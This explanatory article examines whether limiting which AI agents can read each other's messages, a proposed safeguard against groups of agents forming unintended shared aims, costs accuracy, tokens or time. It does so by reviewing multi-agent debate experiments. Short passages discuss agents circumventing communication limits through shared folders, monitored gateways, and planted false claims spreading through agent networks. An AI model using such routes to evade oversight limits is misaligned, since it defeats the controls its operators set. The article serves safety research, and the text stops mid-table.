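# Whether sparse communication among AI agents imposes a capability tax

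## What is a capability tax, and when is communication sparse?

Developers often put several AI agents to work on one job. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can read messages, act (for example, by searching the web or running code) and send messages of its own. The developer can let every agent read what every other agent writes, or let each one communicate with only a few others. Some researchers favour restricting communication as a safeguard. Like most safeguards, this may impose a capability tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer loses by adopting a safeguard, compared with the best system that lacks it.

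The safeguard is meant to address the risk that a group of agents might pursue aims that nobody gave to any of its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can form group agents much as people form corporations, and that the group's motives may differ from those of its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the same danger as "emergent agency". Fewer links should make it harder for agents to settle on a shared aim, and there is some evidence for the general mechanism. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), language models playing a game in which they had to agree on a word mostly agreed sooner in denser networks. However, *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out that sparse links slow the correction of a mistake as well as its spread.

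### Topology, density and diameter

The topology of a group is the graph of who can read whom. Each agent is a point, and a link joins two agents that can read each other's messages. (Links can also run one way, from a sender to a receiver that cannot answer, but the counts below assume two-way links.) Density is the number of links divided by the number possible. With V agents there are V(V − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a group with E links has density

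D = 2E / (V(V − 1)),

which is the formula that Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, use. It runs from 0, where nobody reads anybody, to 1, where everybody reads everybody. A group with density 1 is fully connected.

Sparse groups come in several shapes. In a ring, each agent exchanges messages with two fixed neighbours. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no links among themselves. An orchestrator forms a star with its workers when it assigns them subtasks and they report back only to it. A tree is any connected graph without loops, such as a star or a company hierarchy with several layers of managers.

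The diameter of a topology is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. It matters because agents usually exchange messages in rounds, and information then moves one link per round. Li and colleagues saw this in a star of six agents, one of which ran on a stronger model than the rest. The stronger agent's answer reached all the others in one round when that agent was at the centre, but took two when it was at the edge, because the central agent had to pass the answer on.

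| Topology | Agents | Links | Density | Peer messages read per round | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 6 | 6 | 0.40 | 12 | 3 |
| Star | 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 10 | 2 |
| Two-branch tree | 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 10 | 4 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 15 | 1.00 | 30 | 1 |
| Ring | 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 200 | 50 |
| Star | 100 | 99 | 0.02 | 198 | 2 |
| Two-branch tree | 100 | 99 | 0.02 | 198 | 12 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 4,950 | 1.00 | 9,900 | 1 |

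(In the two-branch tree each agent has at most two agents directly below it, and the layers fill from the top.)

Density is a rather crude measure. At 100 agents, the ring, the star and the tree have practically the same density, yet a message may need 50 steps to cross the ring and never needs more than two to cross the star. The star is faster because everything goes through one agent, which reads 99 messages a round. Density also falls as a group grows, even when nothing changes for any single agent. A member of a ring reads two neighbours whether the ring has six members or 100, but the density drops from 0.4 to 0.02.

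There is no natural threshold below which communication counts as sparse. Here the word means a density well below 1, which is best read alongside the number of agents in each case. Li and colleagues ran most of their experiments with six agents, partly because smaller groups offer few densities to compare and larger ones cost too much to run. The sparsest connected topology in which six agents all have the same number of links is a ring. Their sparsest regular group therefore had a density of 0.4, far above 0.02.

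### Multi-agent debate, step by step

Most of the direct evidence on sparse communication comes from multi-agent debate, a procedure that uses several copies of a model to get better answers. Li and colleagues describe a typical version.

1. The program gives the same question to every agent, and each agent writes a solution alone. Some randomness in how the model picks its words makes the solutions differ.
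2. The program then pastes into each agent's prompt the solutions that its linked peers wrote in the previous round, restates the question and asks for an updated answer. All agents revise at the same time, so nobody sees a peer's revision until the round after. This step can repeat for several rounds.
3. If the agents still disagree at the end, the program takes a majority vote among all of them.

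The topology is used only in the second step, to determine which agents' solutions the program pastes into each agent's prompt. The final vote counts every agent, however sparse the links. A debate in a ring is therefore less fragmented than its links alone suggest, because the final answer combines votes from agents that never read each other's solutions.

A ring of six agents has six links, and each link carries two answers per round of debate, one in each direction, so the agents read 12 peer answers in total. A fully connected group of six has 15 links, so its agents read 30. The total grows in proportion to the number of agents in a ring, but roughly with the square of that number in a fully connected group. At 100 agents, the totals are 200 and 9,900. For text-only maths problems, Li and colleagues told the agents to keep solutions within 100 words. At that length, each agent in a fully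 connected group of 100 would read up to 9,900 words of other agents' reasoning per round, compared with up to 200 in a ring.

Developers pay for this reading by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Token costs fall less steeply than the number of answers. Going from 30 answers to 12 is a 60 per cent cut, but Li and colleagues measured savings of 41.5 and 43.6 per cent on their two text-only maths tests. This is probably because every agent has to read the question and instructions regardless of its links, and because agents read no peer answers in the opening round. The figures also exclude the tokens that agents write, which providers usually price higher.

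Researchers usually judge sparse debate against fully connected debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and concluded that the field had settled on static, fully connected topologies "by convention rather than systematic comparison". Their review counts a system as debate only if the agents work on the same task and can oppose each other over multiple rounds. This excludes one-way feedback and divisions of labour in which agents do different subtasks and hand over the results. An orchestrator with workers usually falls outside the definition, so a finding about debate does not automatically apply to it.

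### Where the idea of a tax comes from

The term comes from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The earliest source listed in the *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any task people can do. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the idea in an April 2020 talk, "Current work in AI alignment". According to the EA Forum, he distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making AI systems easier to align or favouring kinds of system that already are.

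The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, notes that the word "tax" is slightly misleading because it covers developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked how a safe system might lose to an unsafe one, and distinguished performance (how well it does the task), cost (what it takes to build and run) and date (how soon it can exist). Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* between a performance tax, a development tax for the effort of aligning the model, and a time-to-deployment tax for the delay before release.

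Leike also suggested a way to turn lost performance into money. Suppose the safer model scores lower on some task. Let it spend more computation per question until it recovers the old score, and call the extra computation the tax. If the model has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, computation doubles and the tax is 100 per cent. (Leike's other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, he puts at 40 per cent. The extra computation is three more answers on a tenth of the tasks, which makes 30.)

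This conversion works well for groups of agents, with one adjustment about time. Kokotajlo's "date" and Leike's "time to deployment" both concern how long it takes to produce a system. Changing which agents read each other's messages in a debate program is a small edit and should barely delay a release. The delay that matters occurs while the system runs, when a sparse group needs more rounds than a dense one to do the same work. Kokotajlo counts speed as part of performance, but for a communication limit it seems better to measure the two separately, since accuracy, token use and waiting time can move in different directions.

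Suppose six fully connected agents reach a certain accuracy after one round of exchange, while six agents in a ring, each reading only its two neighbors' answers, need two rounds to reach it. The agents in the ring read 24 peer answers in total instead of 30, but they wait through twice as many exchanges and write an extra set of answers. Whether this counts as a tax depends on what the developer is charged for reading and writing answers, and on how much the delay matters. The ring may be the better choice for someone running a large batch of questions overnight, but probably not for someone with a customer waiting.

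### How a tax can be negative

A safeguard sometimes improves performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested a safeguard consisting of a long prompt with 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They gave models of different sizes the same tests with and without the prompt. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Whether the safeguard imposed a tax therefore depended on the model and the task, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the tax.

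*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant tax, once expected, now looks increasingly unlikely in general. When communication is limited, the tax on token use is negative almost by definition, because agents that read fewer messages use fewer tokens if the number of agents and rounds stays the same. The effect on accuracy is still an open question.

There is a puzzle in this, though. If a sparse group beats a dense one, a developer who cares nothing for safety can run the sparse group too. Written out for a fixed budget, the tax is

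tax = (best score of any system) − (best score of any system that obeys the limit).

A developer without the limit can also use any system that obeys it, so the first term is never smaller than the second and the tax is never negative. Negative figures appear when the comparison uses an ordinary system instead of the best unconstrained one. The models in Askell and colleagues' experiment ran without the prompt, but anyone could have added it. Similarly, a ring that outscores a fully connected group has a negative tax relative to common practice, but its tax relative to what an unconstrained developer could do is at best zero.

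The negative figure is still useful because developers do run ordinary systems, and one who learns that a safer arrangement also works better has a selfish reason to switch. But a gain over the default does not prove that the limit itself imposes no capability tax.

### Three comparisons that look alike

Experiments on groups of agents tend to report one of three comparisons, and readers can easily mistake any of them for a measurement of the capability tax.

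Work on topology most often compares sparse with fully connected communication. Li and colleagues fix a graph before the debate starts, run the same questions through graphs of different density, and compare accuracy and token use. Because the experimenters choose every graph, such a test can show whether removing links from a standard debate hurts performance, but not what the agents would have achieved if they, or a developer free to choose any topology, had picked the links to suit the problem.

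Comparing many agents with one tests whether the group was worth assembling. The single-agent baseline should have all the group's information and the same token budget, since otherwise the group may win by using more tokens. Li and colleagues include a version of this baseline called self-consistency, in which one model answers the question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This comparison bears on the tax indirectly. A communication limit does not restrict a lone agent, so a developer under the limit can always use one instead. Where a single agent does as well as any group, the limit does not reduce capability, but only because the task did not need a group.

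The capability tax is measured by comparing agents under an imposed topology with agents that may contact whichever peers they find useful and change those choices as the work goes on. The free system is the baseline because it is what a developer would give up by accepting a limit. But free agents may choose badly and flood each other with messages. A sensible developer would then restrict them anyway, for efficiency, and the restricted group would become the baseline. An experiment that uses freely chosen links as its baseline may therefore underestimate the tax.

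Suppose that on some task a fully connected group scores 70, a ring scores 72, a single agent scores 68, and a group that chooses its own links (the free group) scores 75. Suppose also that the ring is the best topology the limit permits and that nothing beats the free group. The ring gains two points over the fully connected group and four over the single agent, but neither comparison measures the tax, which is the three-point gap between the ring and the free group. If the single agent scored 74, the tax would shrink to one point, because the developer would use the single agent instead of the ring.

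### Communication limits and pruning

Pruning means removing links between agents because they add cost without improving results. A communication limit is a rule, kept for safety, about which agents may exchange messages. The two may leave the same graph, but they differ on tasks where another link would help, because a developer who prunes will restore the link and one who keeps a limit will not. The capability tax arises on those same tasks, so the success of pruning is weaker evidence that limits impose little tax than it first appears. It shows that some sparse graph, selected for its results, works well.

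Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) illustrate this distinction in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They note that work on existing tools, such as AgentPrune, which removes redundant or harmful messages, and G-Designer, which learns a topology for each task, mainly optimises accuracy, robustness or cost. They then ask when a topology can be both accurate and resistant to the spread of an error. In their example, each of 32 agents has an independent answer that is right 65 per cent of the time, and takes the majority among its own answer and its neighbours'. To be right 90 per cent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours. But a false claim dies out only if each agent that holds it passes it on, on average, to fewer than one other. With the rates they assume, that requires fewer than 25 neighbours if agents accept a third of the false claims that reach them, and no more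 than 12 if they accept two-thirds. In the two-thirds case no topology meets both demands, and somebody pruning for accuracy would stop at 16 neighbours, four more than safety allows.

The numbers are illustrative, and real agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, which breaks the assumption of independence. Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false claim with one agent and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average was 0.67 in a ring and 1.67 in a fully connected group, which is a third of the neighbours who heard the claim in both cases. The model was following reliability scores that the experimenters displayed next to each claim, so the result shows that a claim reaches more agents when there are more links, but it provides little evidence about how gullible agents are.

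In their theory, if each agent has a fixed allowance of communication and splits it among its recipients, adding recipients weakens every link, so density no longer changes how easily an error takes hold. A safety rule could in principle cap the volume of messages without limiting the links between agents.

Unlike pruning, a limit on communication also has to hold when agents try to get round it. Tomašev and colleagues propose firewalls between groups of agents with different functions. An agent that executes code, for example, would have to send any request to an agent with data access through a slow, monitored gateway. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which sets out a test for when a group of agents acts as a single one, points to shared memory and a shared environment as other ways agents interact. Two agents without a link can still leave notes for each other in a shared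 folder. A developer who wants to limit communication, and not just prune links, has to close or monitor that folder, and this work is also part of the tax.

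## Does sparse debate match fully connected debate?

The idea that agents debate just as well when each reads only a few of the others' messages comes from 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues. *PEAR* (2026) and *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), which study ways of choosing links between agents, both assume that sparse debate can match or beat fully connected debate with less computation. This is probably true for small groups answering short questions, but the original experiments were too small to establish it, and one later test is evidence against it.

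### The original experiments

Li and colleagues ran six agents through five rounds of debate, including an opening round in which each agent answered alone. They compared four topologies, in which every agent read five, four, three or two of its peers respectively, giving densities of 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5 (the ring).

Most of the questions were mathematical. GPT-3.5 answered linear-equation problems from the MATH dataset, school word problems from GSM8K, and plain arithmetic. GPT-4o answered questions from MathVista, which combines maths with pictures.

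In the other tests, the agents labelled data of the kind developers use to train models. Each agent read two dialogues and chose the more helpful one or, in a separate test, the more harmless one. The score was how often the group's choice matched a human's, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model with openly available weights, each took both tests.

| Task | Model | Vote only | Fully connected | Density 4/5 | Density 3/5 | Ring (2/5) | Input tokens saved by ring |
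|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (linear equations) | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-3.5 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 34.5% |
| MathVista | GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness | Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
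| Harmlessness | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness | Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

(Accuracy in per cent. "Vote only" is self-consistency with six answers.)

On MATH, the fully connected group scored 64.0 per cent and the ring 66.0. On GSM8K, both scored 84.5. The ring led by 1.2 points on MathVista and by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the labelling tasks. Li and colleagues also tried a chess task, where the two groups scored nearly the same. With a smaller group of four agents on GSM8K, the ring scored 82.7 and the fully connected group 81.7.

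Li and colleagues also report larger gains for sparse debate, of up to 7.5 points on MATH and 6.5 on GSM8K, but these are gains over the vote without debate. The best sparse results beat fully connected debate by 3.5 points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K, and neither comes from the ring. Picking the best of several sparse topologies also somewhat favors sparsity, because even if all four topologies were equally good, one of the three sparse ones would come top three times out of four.

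Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with density. Averaged over the eight rows of the table, the ring is 0.9 points above the fully connected group, density 4/5 is 0.3 above it, and density 3/5 is 0.8 below. The most striking case is MathVista, where density 3/5 scored 55.4, nearly three points below full debate and four below the ring. This dip was probably noise. It is hard to see why reading three peers should be worse than reading either two or five, and the gap between density 3/5 and full debate shrank to 0.4 points when Li and colleagues ran MathVista again with less randomness in the model's choice of words. A two-point gain could therefore be noise too.

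### How much can 100 questions show?

Each GPT row in the table comes from 100 questions and each Mistral row from 500. If a group has a true accuracy p and answers n randomly chosen questions, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a group scores 65 per cent on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.8 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 56 to 74 per cent. With 500 questions, the interval extends about 4 points either side of the score. All the differences between the ring and the fully connected group are well inside these margins.

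This judges the comparison too harshly, though, because all the topologies faced the same questions. Li and colleagues also started every debate from the same set of opening answers, so no topology could benefit from a lucky first round. Sharing questions and opening answers cancels much of the variation, and the comparison then depends only on the questions that one topology gets right and the other gets wrong.

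Suppose that out of 100 questions only the ring is right on six and only the fully connected group is right on four. The ring leads by two points. The standard error of that lead is roughly the square root of the number of split questions divided by n, or √10 / 100, which gives an interval of about 6 points either side. Two separate samples of 100 questions would give about 13. (Li and colleagues do not report how many questions split the topologies, so the 10 here is a guess.)

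Li and colleagues report much smaller error figures for these debates, between 0.2 and 2.3 points. These presumably describe how much the score varies when the same debates run again with the same questions and openings. Fixing the openings therefore helps establish whether the ring did better on these questions, but it helps much less in predicting the result on another 100, which would have different openings and disagreements. If one topology is right and the other wrong on one question in ten, measuring the difference between their scores to within two points would take nearly 1,000 questions.

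The better argument for the ring is that it leads in seven of the eight rows and ties in the other. Its average lead is 0.9 points. Again assuming that one topology is right and the other wrong on one question in ten, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, or somewhat more because the rows share models and datasets. The ring could therefore be about a point worse, but a large loss is unlikely, at least for these models and tasks.

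The tasks were narrow, however. Li and colleagues used only one, fairly easy category of the competition problems in MATH. The groups were also small enough for every opening answer to influence every agent before the vote. In a ring of six, an answer can reach every agent within three exchanges, and five rounds allow four. In a ring of 100, four exchanges would carry an answer to only eight of the other 99 agents.

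### Later tests

*S2-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares fully connected debate with a fixed sparse version in which agents exchange answers only with their neighbours. The experiments used five agents and four rounds, with models ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, arithmetic, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

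Zeng and colleagues report 22 comparisons between sparse and fully connected groups. The sparse group scored higher in 13 and lower in nine, with an average lead of 0.4 points. On GPQA it scored higher with all five models, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. On MATH it scored lower with four of the five, and the largest deficit was with GPT-4o, at 76.7 against 79.0. Zeng and colleagues do not state how many questions they used, so confidence intervals can't be calculated, but the results look much like what two equally good topologies would produce.

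The token savings were smaller than in the original experiments, partly because Zeng and colleagues counted the tokens agents write as well as those they read. The fixed sparse group typically used about 18 per cent fewer tokens than the fully connected one. Group size also matters, since a ring of five removes a smaller share of the links than a ring of six. With eight agents on GSM8K, the sparse group used 34 per cent fewer tokens and scored 86.5, against 86.7 for the fully connected group.

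S2-MAD, Zeng and colleagues' method, goes further than a fixed sparse graph. It divides the agents into groups and removes any message whose answer matches the recipient's own or repeats one the recipient has already received. An agent with no new messages skips the round. In the most favourable case, GPT-4 on GSM8K, this used 94.5 per cent fewer tokens than full debate and scored slightly higher. Zeng and colleagues report a performance loss below 2 per cent, but their own tables include larger losses of 2.7 points on MMLU with GPT-4, 3.4 on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini and 3.7 on MATH with GPT-4o.

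*CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also promotes a method of its own, with full debate and neighbour-only debate as baselines. The group had five different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The larger experiment used 1,000 questions per benchmark, though that can't be quite right for GPQA, which has 448 by the paper's own description. Neighbour-only debate did at least as well as full debate on all four benchmarks. It led by less than one point on MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by almost eight points on LongBench, a test of understanding long documents.

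In their data, which group scored higher depended on the number of rounds. In a smaller experiment covering eight benchmarks, the fully connected group led by an average of 60.3 to 57.5 after three rounds, but the neighbour-only group led by 62.2 to 59.8 after five. Anyone who stopped at round three would have concluded that sparse communication lowers scores, and a developer who needs a quick answer might conclude the same.

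*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) reports the contrary result. Six agents connected in a fixed ring scored 1.5 to 2.5 points below a fully connected group on each of GSM8K, LogiQA (logic) and StrategyQA (common sense). The experiments again used GPT-3.5, with up to three rounds of exchange and 300 questions from each benchmark.

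| Experiment | Benchmark | Vote only | Fully connected | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | MATH | 47.4 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 46.3 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPQA | 29.1 | 30.6 | 32.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | LongBench | 43.4 | 46.3 | 54.1 |
| Gou and Liu | GSM8K | 78.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Gou and Liu | LogiQA | 72.4 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Gou and Liu | StrategyQA | 80.2 | 83.5 | 82.0 |

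Gou and Liu used 300 questions, so any one of the differences they found could be chance. Their ring also used 70 to 72 per cent fewer tokens than the fully connected group, which the missing links alone can't explain. Each agent in a ring of six reads two peer answers instead of five, so if messages and debates had stayed the same length, token use could have fallen by at most 60 per cent. The ring probably also had shorter messages or fewer rounds, in which case its lower accuracy may not be due to the missing links.

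Gou and Liu's own method, DySCo, chooses two peers for each agent to read in each round and beat full debate by about 2 points on all three benchmarks. This is weak evidence for sparse communication itself, because DySCo also compresses messages, gives trusted agents more weight in the vote and stops early once the agents settle. Without the trust weights, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.3 to 81.5, slightly below full debate's 82.0.

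These experiments should not be averaged into one figure. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate system and warn that comparisons across papers are unreliable when those decisions go unstated. Also, none of these comparisons uses a model released after 2024, and Gou and Liu were still using GPT-3.5 in 2026. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes on benchmarks such as GSM8K, so a ring and a fully connected group would score about the same, but only because there would be little for debate to correct.

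### What does voting achieve on its own?

A sparse topology can lose only the benefit of communication, which may be small. These debates all end in a vote, and a vote among independent answers already tends to beat a single answer. If most of the benefit of debate comes from the vote, a ring that matches full debate has preserved only a small gain from communication.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives some reason to think so. It treats an agent's chance of being right as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a debate, this means that reading other agents' answers turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, and that these changes cancel out on average.

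The paper tracks the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of fully connected debate. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, accuracy fell from 77.4 to 72.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent on formal logic. It also fell by nearly five points on arithmetic, and changed by about a point or less on four other benchmarks. Debate therefore sometimes lowered accuracy, whereas a fair game would leave it unchanged on average. The paper also tests sparse debate on formal logic with two small models. At each step, the agents' current accuracy was about equal to their average accuracy over five separate runs of the next round.

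If agents are no more likely to be right after reading each other's answers, voting after the debate has no obvious advantage over voting before it. It may well be worse, since agents that have debated tend to make the same mistakes. If so, removing some or even all of the links between agents would not reduce accuracy.

The other experiments are more favourable to debate. In Li and colleagues' MATH test, a single GPT-3.5 agent scored 58.0 per cent, a vote among six scored 60.0 and full debate scored 64.0, so voting accounts for only a third of the improvement. On arithmetic it accounts for about 60 per cent. In Gou and Liu's LogiQA test, one agent scored 68.1, a vote scored 72.4 and full debate scored 76.8, so voting accounts for about half.

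These votes used only six answers, however, which take much less compute than a debate. Zeng and colleagues compared full debate with a vote among 40 independent answers. Across three models and 14 comparisons, each method won seven, and the vote used fewer tokens in all but one. On GSM8K, the vote won with all three models. But on the labelling tasks, accuracy did not improve when Li and colleagues increased the number of independent answers from six to 30.

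It is fairer to judge a sparse topology by how much of debate's advantage over a simple vote it keeps. Gou and Liu's result looks more serious by this measure. Their ring lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, which is small relative to a score of 82.0 but more than half of the 3.5 points that full debate had added to the vote. It also lost more than half of the advantage on LogiQA and a little under half on StrategyQA. By contrast, the ring kept the whole advantage or increased it in the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues. Some of these cases are uninformative, such as GPT-3.5 on harmlessness, where full debate beat the vote by only half a point, so there was almost no advantage to lose.

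A good test therefore needs a group that does not communicate. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which the same agents answer with the same settings and final vote under five topologies, from no communication to fully connected. The test also needs a task on which communication clearly helps. Zeng and colleagues' GPQA results come closest to meeting this second requirement. With GPT-3.5, the vote among 40 answers scored 32.0 per cent, full debate 41.4 and the sparse group 45.0. With GPT-4 the figures were 53.0, 59.7 and 60.7, and with Llama-3.1-8B they were 33.5, 37.0 and 40.0. The agents gained from communication, and they kept all of that gain when each read only its neighbours' answers.

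## Why can hearing from fewer peers do no harm?

Li and colleagues found that groups of agents connected in a ring did about as well as fully connected groups. They suggest that agents with fewer peers are misled by fewer wrong answers, and that sparse groups take longer to agree, so their members keep revising. They concede that they have no rigorous proof. Other researchers point out that mistakes spread less far when there are fewer links. Much older research on human and simulated groups has produced conflicting answers to nearly the same question.

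### Misleading answers

Li and colleagues define Q(n, p) as the probability that an agent answers correctly after reading n solutions, of which a share p are correct. To estimate it, they put ready-made solutions into an agent's prompt and counted how often the agent then answered correctly. They varied n from two to five, matching the number of peers an agent reads in each of their four topologies, and set p at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.

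Reading more of the solutions made a correct answer more likely on easier questions, where most of the solutions were correct, and much less likely on harder questions, where most were wrong. A longer prompt can't be the whole explanation for the drop, because longer prompts went with better answers on the easier questions.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from three GSM8K questions, with 100 runs each. A hundred runs pin down a probability to within about 10 points for the question at hand, but three questions can't show how common the pattern is. (Some of the combinations are also impossible, such as a quarter of two solutions, so a few of the estimates must involve rounding or interpolation.)

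The pattern is at least what one would expect if agents go along with the majority, because extra peers then strengthen whichever answer is already more common. Suppose each answer is independently right with probability 0.7, and an agent adopts the majority view among its own answer and those it reads. It will be right 78 per cent of the time if it reads two peers and 84 per cent if it reads four. If each answer is right with probability 0.4, the agent will be right 35 per cent of the time with two peers and 32 per cent with four.

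This is only a partial explanation. GPT-3.5 got 80 per cent of the GSM8K questions right by voting alone, so easy questions probably outnumbered hard ones, and reading more peers should have helped on balance. But reading more peers made no clear difference in the debates.

The final vote probably explains why hearing from fewer peers can do no harm. Suppose six agents are split between two answers, and each adopts the majority answer among its own and those it reads. If the split starts at four to two, a fully connected group becomes unanimous after one exchange. In a ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbors, the two minority agents keep their answer if they sit next to each other, because each reads one agent that agrees and one that disagrees, and its own answer makes the majority. If they sit apart, they switch. Either way, the initial majority wins the final vote, as it does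 when the split starts at five to one. Unless the split starts at three to three, agents that only count answers always reach the same result in a ring as in a fully connected group, and they would have reached it by voting without any debate.

So in a group of this size, agents that only count their peers' answers lose nothing by having fewer links, but debate doesn't help them either. When debate beats a vote, it is presumably because agents also weigh the reasoning they read, so one agent with a good argument can persuade several that were wrong. A sparse group can keep that benefit if the argument reaches enough agents before the vote, as it easily can in a ring of six.

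### Later agreement

Li and colleagues noticed that once all the agents in a debate give the same answer, they rarely change it. They therefore counted the rounds before a group became unanimous, which they call the effective rounds of debate. Sparser groups had more effective rounds on both the reasoning and the labelling tasks. Li and colleagues compare this to letting a single model reason for longer, which often improves its answers.

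Having fewer links certainly delays agreement, but it is less clear that the delay improves the answer. In the ring where two neighbours hold out against four, the disagreement can last for any number of rounds without changing the vote. Delay helps only if something happens in the meantime, such as an agent noticing a flaw in the majority's reasoning. A group may also disagree for longer simply because information spreads slowly through it.

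The best test of extra rounds is in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, where eight agents debated for up to 14 rounds, each reading two peers per round. With GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks, average accuracy was close to its peak between rounds two and five. Groups that stopped at round three averaged 77.3 per cent and used about a fifth as many tokens as groups that ran all 14 rounds, which averaged 76.9. The study repeated the comparison on three benchmarks with other models. Stopping early raised average accuracy from 79.3 to 82.0 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna but lowered it from 84.0 to 82.2 with GPT-4.1, mostly because of a drop on GSM8K. Longer debates may therefore sometimes help.

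The same study also compared two versions of the debate with equal density. In one, the agents formed a ring. In the other, each agent read two randomly chosen peers per round, which spread answers through the group much faster. The ring averaged 76.3 per cent after 14 rounds, slightly below the 76.9 for random peers, which suggests that slow spread is not valuable in itself.

The first extra round or two may still help. Sun and colleagues' neighbour-only groups trailed full debate after three rounds but led after five, which fits the idea that sparse groups need more time. That is a reason to give them enough rounds to catch up, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that they reach better answers because they argue for longer.

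Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, also measured conversation length. Two agents writing code together averaged 9.3 turns when the code was correct and 9.8 when it was not. With deliberately planted errors, the averages were 8.9 and 11.6. Huang and colleagues conclude that more rounds do not make a group more resilient. But hard problems probably cause both long conversations and failures, so the comparison can't show what extra turns would do for a given problem.

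### The spread of errors

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how far one agent's mistake spreads. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered MMLU questions. The researchers picked 500 questions the group normally got right, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong too. They started with a fully connected group and removed links at random until only a chain remained, in which each agent reads just the one before it. They then took 500 questions the group normally got wrong, gave one agent the right answer, and checked whether the group corrected itself.

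Their measure, which they call the total counterfactual topology effect, is

TCTE = (1/N) Σ CAPEᵢ / √dᵢ,

where N is the number of agents, dᵢ is the number of links agent i has, and CAPEᵢ is 1 if interfering with agent i changes whether the final answer is correct, and 0 if it doesn't. On the first set of questions, the chain's figure was up to 19 per cent lower than the fully connected group's, so it was better at containing errors. On the second set, the fully connected group's figure was 10.5 per cent higher than the chain's, so it was better at spreading a correct answer.

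The division by √dᵢ shrinks the contribution of agents with many links, which understates the effect of density and makes these percentages too hard to interpret to show that sparsity blocks more errors than insights. If every agent in a group is equally influential, the final answer has to change 1.8 times as often in a fully connected group of six as in a chain for the two to get the same score. On that assumption, and reading the percentages as relative differences, the final answer changed about 2.2 times as often in the fully connected group as in the chain when one agent was wrong, and 2.0 times as often when one agent was right. Extra links therefore spread errors and insights about equally well. Whether the links do good or harm depends on which of the two the agents send more often, and on which the others are more inclined to believe.

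Shen and colleagues found the highest accuracy at moderate sparsity. They then built EIB-Learner, a program that chooses which agents to link for each question. It trains two small neural networks, one to simulate how messages spread in a chain and the other in a fully connected group, and combines their outputs to choose the links. They designed it to give many links to agents likely to be right and few to those likely to be wrong. They tested it with four to six GPT-4o agents.

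| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.4 | 82.3 | 71.4 | 80.8 |
| Vote only | 83.7 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
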